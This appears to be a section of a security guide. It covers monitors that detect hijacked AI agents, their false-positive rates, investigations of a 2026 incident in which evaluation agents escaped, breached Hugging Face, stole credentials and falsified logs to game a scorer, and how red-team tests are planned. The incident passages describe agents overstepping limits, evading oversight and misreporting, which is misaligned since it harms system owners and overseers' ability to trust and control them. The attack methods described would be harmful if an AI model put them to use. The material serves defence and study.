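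TraceAegis uses the levels to split each trace into execution units, short paths that go down one level at a time. This patient's trace becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. The profile therefore doesn't need a separate entry for every combination and order of departments. A language model then turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It also merges rules that share a sequence of tools, so one rule can say that knee pain and arm pain both lead to orthopaedics.

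To check a new session, TraceAegis splits it into units in the same way. The structural check tests whether each unit has occurred before. A session in which the agent fetched the orthopaedics checklist before looking up any symptoms would fail. If every unit passes, the semantic check uses a language model to compare what happened with the rule's conditions. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the session passes the structural check, because that sequence of tools is common, but fails the semantic one.

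The test set has two scenarios, the clinic agent and an agent that handles purchase requests at a carmaker. Each scenario has 1,300 normal behaviours and 300 abnormal ones. In half of the abnormal ones, an improper request or a malicious tool response leads the agent to call tools in a sequence that never occurs in normal sessions. The other half follow a familiar sequence but have the wrong content.

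The paper's headline F1 scores are 0.93 and 0.96. Its introduction gives the lower score to the clinic and the higher to procurement, but its results table reports 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for procurement, and the counts of detected anomalies agree with the table. Both scores come from using DeepSeek-V3 for the rules and the semantic check. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, they were 0.814 and 0.739. DeepSeek-V3 without the profile scored 0.850 and 0.842, so the profile does improve detection.

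The precision, recall and accuracy in the table fit a test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal sessions. They imply false-positive rates of about 3% for the clinic and 7% for procurement. At a 2% attack rate, the formula gives precisions of about 37% for the clinic and 21% for procurement. Both are far higher than the 7.5% in the worked example, but most alerts would still be false.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to look for vulnerabilities in code. The company's red team created 140 abnormal sequences of tool calls, and TraceAegis detected 132 of them (94.3%). This measures recall, but there is no matching count of false alarms in the company's ordinary work.

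This method suits the clinic, the purchasing desk and the vulnerability scanner because they all follow nearly fixed procedures. Users of an email assistant, however, can reasonably ask for almost any combination of reading, searching and sending. The structural check would pass the hijacked email session because it has the same sequence of tools as forwarding an invoice. Only a rule about who may receive what could distinguish the two, and the profile would have to learn that rule from users with very different contacts. The normal traces also have to be free of hijacks, because any hijack among them becomes part of the profile.

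A cruder profile can fail badly when inputs vary. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a monitor that compared statistics of a model's answers with a baseline of normal answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out data, but its false-positive rate rose to 92% when the inputs were as varied as realistic ones. If 2% of sessions are attacks, reviewing the sessions such a detector flags is scarcely better than reviewing sessions at random, even if it catches every attack.

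In the redesign, Yin compared each answer only with normal answers to the same test prompt. This cut the false-positive rate to 30%, and the monitor still caught all of the strong attacks. A later version, which compared the meaning of answers, caught 75% of the weak attacks without adding false positives. But when the model carried out an injected instruction and left no sign of it in its answer, every version caught only 60% of cases. The study is small and uses one family of models, and the method needs normal answers to each prompt, which a company won't have for new requests. With a 2% attack rate and a 30% false-positive rate, only about 6% of alerts would be real, even if the monitor caught every attack.

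### LLM monitors and AlignmentCheck

A monitor with access to the user's request can, in principle, distinguish forwarding an invoice as asked from stealing bank statements. The best-studied example is AlignmentCheck, which Meta released with PromptGuard 2 as part of LlamaFirewall. At each step, it gives a language model the original request and a list of the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest action serves some purpose other than the user's.

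The list leaves out tool outputs, so the stranger's email never reaches the monitor directly. This partly protects the monitor from the attacks on log-reading models described earlier, though an agent can still copy an attacker's words into a tool call's arguments or its own reasoning.

Chennabasappa and colleagues report that AlignmentCheck had over 80% recall and a false-positive rate below 4% on Meta's own test of 300 attacked and 300 harmless scenarios. With 80% recall and a 4% false-positive rate, precision would be about 29% if 2% of scenarios were attacked. On recorded AgentDojo sessions, AlignmentCheck cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, but it also stopped some harmless sessions, which reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 47.7% to 43.1%. AlignmentCheck is also much slower than a small classifier because it calls a large model at every step.

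### Detectors on unfamiliar tools and benchmarks

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several of these approaches under the same conditions in October 2026. They first audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, including those of TraceAegis and LlamaFirewall. In test sets that mixed attacked and harmless samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share, and six didn't test the detector on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some work.

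Their own experiments used two benchmarks. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic traces from five fields, such as email and banking, all written by one language model. Some are "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. The AgentDojo sessions the researchers used were recorded from five commercial models; 2,294 were hijacked and 392 were harmless.

Five detectors were trained on AgentDrift. The simplest used ten features of behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of tool outputs. A second added the number of times each tool was called, and a third, a small neural network, used the order of the tool calls. A fourth searched the full text of the trace for telltale words.

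The fifth copied the architecture of DriftNet, a network that reads the content of each step. Abbasi and colleagues built their own version because Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) had not released their code. *DriftNet* reported an F1 of 0.983 on AgentDrift. The original detector also marks the step where an injection entered and the steps it corrupted, which would save an investigator much of the work of tracing the attack.

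The researchers set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and kept it fixed. They also ran AlignmentCheck's published prompt on two models, the open Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. They did not train AlignmentCheck on either benchmark, and they used its own rule for raising alerts.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | Precision on AgentDrift at a 2% attack rate | AUROC on AgentDojo |
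|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.054 | 0.482 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.076 | 0.473 |
| Order of tools | 0.936 | 0.238 | 0.513 |
| Copy of DriftNet | 0.998 | Over 0.9 | 0.481 |
| Words in the trace | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.073 | 0.930 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.054 | 0.934 |

The detector that uses behaviour and tool counts is almost the same as the one in the worked example. Its AUROC was 0.879, which would look respectable in most papers, with a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. But its precision was 0.076, which means about twelve false alerts for every true one.

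Its precision also depended on which harmless sessions the test included. It was 0.117 with only ordinary sessions and 0.039 with only hard negatives. A vendor could therefore triple the figure by choosing an easier test set, without changing the detector or the attack rate.

To measure the effect of unfamiliar tools, the researchers hid tool names from the detectors at test time. When they hid all of them, the AUROC of the detector that reads the order of tools fell from 0.936 to 0.674, below the 0.830 of the behaviour-only detector, which never used the names. It was already below the behaviour-only detector by the time about half of the tool calls came from hidden tools. Its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% at the same threshold.

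The problem arose because every tool in the training data was known, so the network never learned a useful value for its "unknown tool" input. Hiding a fifth of the tool names at random during training kept the false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0% and, with every name hidden, raised the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794. Companies often add new tools to their agents, so this simple fix seems well worth making.

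The behavioural features had a different weakness, which was that they relied heavily on the length of tool outputs, and an attacker can change that length by planting text. When the researchers lengthened the injected outputs, the recall of the detector that used behaviour and tool counts fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't test whether the longer injections would still have worked on the agent.

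None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on the second benchmark, AgentDojo, where their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. The task itself was learnable, since the same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo sessions.

The near-perfect detectors had probably learned quirks of how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, for example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training traces and under 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless one, so a text search for them gave an AUROC of 0.998. The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a hijack, so it is unclear which difference made the detectors transfer poorly between them.

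AlignmentCheck did transfer, reaching an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B. This may be because it judges whether actions fit the request, which matters in any setting. It flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions but also 17.3% of harmless ones, so at a 2% attack rate most of its alerts would be false (precision 0.096).

Running the monitor on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model than the Llama one, helped on AgentDojo but not on AgentDrift. On AgentDojo, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions, and precision rose to 0.320, though the 95% interval is wide (0.203 to 0.591) because the harmless sample is small. On AgentDrift, it flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions, many more than the Llama version did, and its precision was 0.054.

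These results apply to AlignmentCheck's prompt, not to LlamaFirewall as Meta deploys it, which runs PromptGuard 2 first. Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the transfer result may somewhat overstate performance. Both benchmarks consist of simulated tasks, and nothing in the study suggests that a threshold chosen on either would suit a company's own traffic.

### Thresholds for review and for blocking

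*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes between ranking inputs by risk and deciding whether to allow or block each one under a limit on false positives. A detector may be good enough for ranking but unusable for allow-or-block decisions.

A false alert in a review queue takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a false block interrupts a user's work. Users who are often blocked by mistake will look for a way to switch the detector off.

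As an invented example, suppose a review costs $5 and discovering a hijack early saves $500. A review is then worthwhile whenever p, the probability of a hijack, is above 1%. Suppose also that a wrongful block costs $200 and a correct one prevents $1,000 of harm. Blocking is then worthwhile when 1,000p is greater than 200(1 − p), which means when p is above about 17%. A session with a 7.5% chance of being hijacked is therefore worth reviewing, but not blocking.

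The threshold should also vary with the action. If the agent is about to send bank statements to an unknown address and the possible loss is $10,000, blocking is worthwhile once the probability of an attack reaches about 2%. The threshold should be much higher for a new calendar entry.

A detector that blocks attacks also has less of the session to work with than one that flags sessions for review, because it has to act before the harmful call. Abbasi and colleagues scored finished sessions, so their precision figures apply to review. The same detectors might do worse if they had to decide halfway through.

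Asking the user to confirm an action is a compromise between blocking and allowing it, but false alarms make confirmation less effective. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### What imperfect detectors are good for

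A detector with a precision of 7.6% can still be useful, because security teams would otherwise usually read sessions at random or not at all. In the October study's example, an analyst would read about 200 of every 1,000 sessions and find 15 of the 20 hijacks. Reading 200 at random would find about four. Whether a team can read every alert depends on traffic, since a company with a million sessions a day would get about 200,000 alerts a day.

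A second check on flagged sessions can shrink the review queue. The worked example produced 16 true and 196 false alerts. If a second monitor confirms 90% of the real hijacks and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless sessions, about 14 true and 20 false alerts remain, and precision rises from 7.5% to about 42%. The second monitor can be slow and expensive because it runs on only a fifth of the sessions.

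The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which real detectors don't quite do. In Meta's AgentDojo test, PromptGuard 2 alone cut attack success from 17.6% to 7.5%, and AlignmentCheck alone cut it to 2.9%. Together they cut it to 1.75%, compared with about 1.2% if their misses had been independent. Using both also reduced task completion to 42.7%, a loss of about one in ten of the tasks that agents had completed without the detectors.

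Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code checks proposed actions in two stages. A fast filter, set to be over-cautious, looks at every action, and a slower model then reasons about only the actions the filter flags. In Anthropic's results for 10,000 real tool calls, reported by gu-log (2026), the filter alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and the full system had 0.4%.

The second check also lets some bad actions through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. This sample is small and covers overeager behaviour rather than prompt injection. According to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The false-positive rate is more reliable than these miss rates because it comes from real work.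 However, it applies to single calls. If errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 calls would have at least one false block.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval in sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session. The comparison covers only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, and only those that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, so it can't show how many harmful actions went unnoticed.

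Some customers combine auto mode with other checks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how the payroll company Gusto sends its agents' tool traffic through a proxy that restricts tools and inspects prompts before auto mode makes a decision. The account gives no detection rates.

OpenAI uses an LLM monitor to review sessions of its internal coding agents after the fact. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised a moderate-severity alert and went to human reviewers, and none reached the highest level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for a team to read easily. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so ordinary work produced even fewer.

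The monitor looks for any misaligned behaviour by the agent, whether or not an injection caused it. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal hijacks that both the employees and the monitor missed.

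## What incident investigations show about logs

Incident investigations can show whether a detector raised an alert and whether anyone acted on it, while benchmarks measure only how often a detector raises one. The best documented investigation covers an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published detailed accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers read many of the agents' logs.

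### A research evaluation, not a customer application

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work, and the agents ran without the system prompts and automatic reviews of its commercial products. No outside attacker had hijacked them with a prompt injection. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the intrusion.

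The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's assistant will misbehave. Its lessons about records and alerts apply more widely, because the records and alerts depended on ordinary security tools and on-call staff. Hugging Face's side of the case is the closest to what other companies would face, because it was running a normal production service and at first didn't know who or what was attacking it.

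### OpenAI's first alerts

The first sign came in late May, when an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a shared software server as a message board, as well as some internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did next.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the shared server as a message board and to get into other parts of the network. Detection and investigation had both worked, but the on-call staff then advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

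The agents' activity overloaded the server late on 4 July, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found signs that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the passwords and keys that gave the agents access, and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company deleted the agents' messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

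OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time and did not understand what the agents' communication meant, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The repair suited an ordinary break-in, where closing the security hole keeps the intruder out. But this intrusion came from the company's own evaluation, which the company restarted after the repair.

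This account of the alerts comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of their inquiry. OpenAI's admission about 27 June is embarrassing, which makes it more believable, but no outsider has published a check on who knew what that day or why the staff let the evaluation continue.

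### Detection at Hugging Face

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and had access for more than two days before the company cut them off on Monday 13 July, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise in its security signals. The system found the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of which revealed it alone. That fits the account of Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident and is a former head of research at the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation. He says the agents' early probes were each too weak to trigger an escalation.

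Secondary accounts differ on what went wrong after that. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says several tools produced signals, but their priority stayed too low for anyone to connect them during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face's own disclosure fits the second account better. It says the compromise was found by correlating signals, and its list of fixes includes paging a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week.

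OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, so the mention of any day may matter. Neither company blames weekend staffing, but if agents run all weekend, someone with the authority to stop them has to be available then too.

### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It said an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but that it didn't know which model the agents used. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data.

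On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to its identity systems, which control who may access what. The alert revealed that agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure since 9 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud store.

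The investigation led responders to an outside storage account that the agents had been using. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from that account and contacted Hugging Face to get them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's server in its own evidence.

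The credentials alone would have been weak proof, since many people can obtain leaked keys. But the hostname belonged to OpenAI, and two unrelated attackers would be unlikely to use the same storage account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach, and the alert that started its response was about something else.

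The match depended on both companies having kept identifiers in a form they could compare. Redaction can prevent this. If each company had replaced the credentials and account names in its logs with its own private codes, the companies could not have matched those identifiers until someone decoded them. Companies can avoid this problem by agreeing on one way to compute a one-way code from each credential, then comparing the codes instead of the credentials.

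Publishing identifiers early could also help. Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure contained no hostname or account name that readers could search for in their own logs. Publishing such details can warn an attacker, and Hugging Face may not have found them by then. But if the disclosure had named OpenAI's server, OpenAI would have had a good chance of recognising it.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

The main reconstruction is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary in which the company says it recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

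Its investigators retrieved some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion, from a sandbox the agents had taken over as a base outside both companies. They recovered the commands the agents had issued from these logs. Hugging Face's platform logs recorded activity on the machines that process datasets and in the interfaces other software uses to reach them. Investigators could connect a command to its effect by matching the two sets of logs.

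Neither the platform logs nor the agents' logs would have been enough alone. By noze's daily counts, 4,914 of the 17,600 actions (28%) date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered the production systems, so the platform logs probably held little trace of them. A command in the agents' logs may have achieved nothing, since most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

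The agents had also encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators recovered the rest from the same logs by reproducing the encoding key. A company that replaced only the credentials found by the simple search would have left three quarters of the stolen ones in use.

On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected its customers' data. By 27 July, the reconstruction allowed it to report that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the evaluation's problems and solutions. Records of network traffic also ruled out bulk copying of an internal database.

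The agents' motive was harder to establish. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI's report takes much the same view. Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the new message board, agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

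The same commands fit either motive, so platform logs couldn't show which one the agents had. Written reasoning can be unreliable, but many agents gave similar reasons before they joined in, and those reasons explain why they kept going when they already had the answers, so Wijk and colleagues' conclusion seems stronger. If it is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

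SC Media's *Dead drops in public* presents a small body of evidence that came from neither company. A vendor's threat-monitoring system had automatically catalogued 544 objects in two public repositories where the agents stored files, and had retrieved 510 of them. The upload times cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, but outsiders can use the files to check the companies' accounts of that period.

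### Language models as investigators

Hugging Face used language models to rebuild the timeline, decode files and list the credentials involved. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models hosted by their developers, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

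The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The switch also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same obstacle while working at OpenAI's offices, and could proceed only after OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters on cybersecurity work.

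Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model for this purpose before an incident. Many companies that build on a hosted model have no other model ready, and may discover the problem only during an attack.

A model that agrees to analyze an incident can still make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days, and their analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An attacking agent had used stolen credentials to change Hugging Face's code and had given the change an innocent label. A third analysis agent described this change but did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive.

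The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose logs they were reading. The Indian Express quotes Wijk as calling the analysis "very credulous". The same problem is likely to arise when investigating a prompt injection. If a hijacked email assistant wrote that the finance department had approved a transfer, a model summarising the log may repeat the approval as fact. The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the intrusion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it sometimes misled them deliberately.

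They limited these risks by checking samples against the raw records. For instance, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the logged action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. A company can use the same method on a far smaller log without having to trust the model's summary.

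SANS reports that fragments of code from the benchmark, scattered across Hugging Face's machines, looked just like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Sorting the harmless fragments from the dangerous ones wasn't worth the effort, so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

### Failures to record, to connect and to act

The transcripts that OpenAI supplied had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them, and tested their method on 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could retrieve. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because the system had reset the agents' containers. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified entries. These were small tests that were easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler changes.

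These gaps made the later investigation slower and less certain, but they don't explain why the intrusion went ahead. By 27 June, OpenAI had enough evidence to know that agents were communicating without permission and exploring its network.

Failures to connect records did more harm. One team had noticed a message board in May, responders found one in June, and the people who managed the July incident did not know about it. OpenAI also recorded the agents' reasoning, but it had focused its monitoring of such reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, not on research workloads. At Hugging Face, several weak signals were informative only when combined.

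More logging would not have solved this. Each incident needs an owner who can see earlier ones, and alerts about the same agent, account or server should go in the same case file. For the email assistant, that would mean linking one user's complaint about a strange message to a detector's alert from another user's session the week before.

Failures to act differ from the other failures because the right people already have the information. The clearest example is the decision of 27 June. At that time, stopping an evaluation required a reason, but OpenAI has since changed its rules for such decisions. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

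The rule also interrupts staff more often, so it works only if false alerts are rare. The July evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly paged staff about one agent in 1,000, a run of 20,000 agents would produce 20 false pages, each with a half-hour deadline.

A company with a customer-facing assistant can write a similar rule in advance. It needs to decide who may switch off the sending tool, who may suspend the whole application, and what happens if nobody answers. For the last case, OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation automatically when staff don't respond to a page.

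### Replaying the incident through a monitor

OpenAI later tested whether its production controls would have caught the agents. One of these controls is auto-review, which comes with Codex, the company's coding agent. A second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions, and either blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on recorded sessions from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session tested.

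OpenAI now uses a monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and actions during research. The company says that if the monitor had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

These results are good evidence that the behaviour was recognisable from the records. However, they measure recall on a single incident, so a monitor that flagged every action would also have passed. OpenAI does not report how many sessions it tested or how often harmless research triggered false alarms.

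Hindsight may also have helped. OpenAI says that knowing about the incident has made its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. If engineers tuned and tested a monitor on the same sessions, the score would overstate how well it would detect the next incident. OpenAI doesn't say whether they did this with either monitor.

A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a block. They might have given up, but they had spent days replacing failed approaches with new ones. Testers have to run the task again with the control in place to learn how the agents respond to it.

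OpenAI did run new tests for another safeguard, Codex's standard software and system prompt. In preliminary experiments with this safeguard, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task was less than 1% of what it was with the lighter prompts used for research models. These experiments are better evidence of prevention than a replay, because the agents could react to the change. They still provide little evidence about an assistant that faces a determined attacker, because nobody in them tried to turn the agents against their instructions.

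Even a perfect flag has no effect unless software blocks the action or a person responds. Auto-review can block a call without a person, which would have removed the kind of decision that went wrong on 27 June. The reasoning monitor mainly alerts people, so its extra day of warning would have helped only if they had stopped the evaluation in response.

### Investigations of deployed services

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations. The attackers had told the model it was doing defensive security work. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

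Because the attackers were customers, their requests passed through Anthropic's service. Its records were good evidence of what the attackers had asked for and how the model had responded, and Anthropic used them to estimate that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign. The records were weaker evidence of what had happened inside the targets' networks. Some credentials that Claude reported obtaining did not work, so a count of its reported successes would have been too high. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

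Logs sometimes don't show whether an application opened a file. Until August 2025, the fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier left some file access out of customers' audit logs. A customer investigating a suspected leak from before then can use an entry as evidence that Copilot opened a file, but can't conclude from a missing entry that it didn't. The customer would need another record, such as one kept by the file store, and may not have one.

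### Incidents that leave no report

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, understands what happened and publishes it. The July intrusion might easily have remained two separate cases, an attack by unknown agents at Hugging Face and an evaluation that went wrong at OpenAI.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 other incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including attempts to hide what they had done. METR, the non-profit research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, had documented them using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The July case was therefore not unique, but how common such behaviour is remains unknown, because nobody knows how many incidents the companies missed or how many agent sessions the 44 came from. Reporting such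 incidents is also still voluntary in the United States, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained to The Indian Express.

Published cases are likely to overrepresent noisy incidents and to make logs and detectors look more effective against quiet ones than they are. OpenAI's agents scanned a network, overloaded a server and left thousands of recorded actions, whereas a hijacked email assistant might make one file search and send one message, both with valid permissions.

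For the same reason, case reports cannot establish what share of attacks a company's logs and staff would catch, however many reports there are. To measure that share, the company has to stage some attacks itself, so that it knows about them in advance, and count how many its staff find. OpenAI is now adding automated probes to its research environment that regularly test whether its controls work.

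## How a red-team test is planned and scored

A staged attack can show different things depending on what the testers choose beforehand, such as what the attacker can see and how often the attacker may try. A company might stage one to find out whether a stranger's email can make its email assistant send out a user's files.

### Permission and scope

Testers first need written permission from whoever owns the systems they will attack. For the email assistant, that may include the firms that host the model and run the mail server. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes the rules for Google's AI red team. Its members may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages, and they may not bribe or threaten anyone. They never touch real customer data, even when they find a weakness that would expose it, and instead attack synthetic accounts they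 create.

For the email test, the company can create a fictional user with an invented inbox and bank statements, put a unique marker in each statement, and set up an outside address that the testers control. Everything else should match production, including the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and detectors. If a tester switches off a filter, the result no longer applies to the production system.

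Google's testers also keep a detailed log of everything they do. The log gives the company an audit trail and helps defenders distinguish the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, both sides compare the log with the defenders' detections to see what the defenders missed.

### The threat model and the injection points

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that Microsoft's AI red team describes an attack by naming the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness those methods exploit and the impact. They recommend starting from the impact and working backwards, because testers who start from a favourite technique may find something that harms nobody.

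For the email assistant, the worst outcome is probably private files leaving the company. The threat model might then describe a stranger who knows the user's address and can practise on another copy of the product, but can't see the user's files, the system prompt or the assistant's summaries. The stranger may send up to 20 emails. The user asks for a summary of the overnight mail, and the attack succeeds if any marked text reaches the outside address.

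Next, the testers list every place where an outsider's text can reach the model. These include email bodies, subject lines, sender names, attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents that the file search returns. The testers need to try attacks through each one, since a filter that checks email bodies may not check attachments.

### Testing the application as well as the model

A test of the model alone supplies text containing a planted instruction and checks whether the model follows it. The surrounding application also affects whether an attack succeeds. A confirmation screen may stop an attack that worked on the model, while an ordinary software flaw may give attackers a route that a model test would not cover.

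*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a test of a bank's chatbot before its launch. Testers from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, took control of the database server through an exposed interface, which a better system prompt would not have prevented. The application also accepted the chat history from the user's side without checking it, so the testers added false entries that appeared to carry the developer's authority and got the model to make unauthorised changes to accounts. Most of the recommended repairs are conventional code, such as verifying the history with a cryptographic signature.

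The same model can also behave very differently between settings. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A buyer who saw only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk of using the model to navigate web pages.

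These differences limit the value of standard tests. Pelaseyed (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Agents*, writes that the security vendor Superagent had hoped to build a single test suite for all agents, but abandoned the idea after about 50 assessments because no two agents were the same. Superagent sells custom assessments, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the conclusion matches the Google team's experience that most AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product.

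### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Testers can work through a prepared list of attacks or revise each attempt based on the result of the last. A fixed list takes little effort to run and repeat, and is good for comparing two versions of a product. But developers may have trained the model or its filters on the same attacks, and a real attacker can write new ones.

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment on this difference, using an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the simulated office used in several of the detector studies. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on held-out tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

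In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in published research. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one defence, MetaSecAlign, while the researchers' adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

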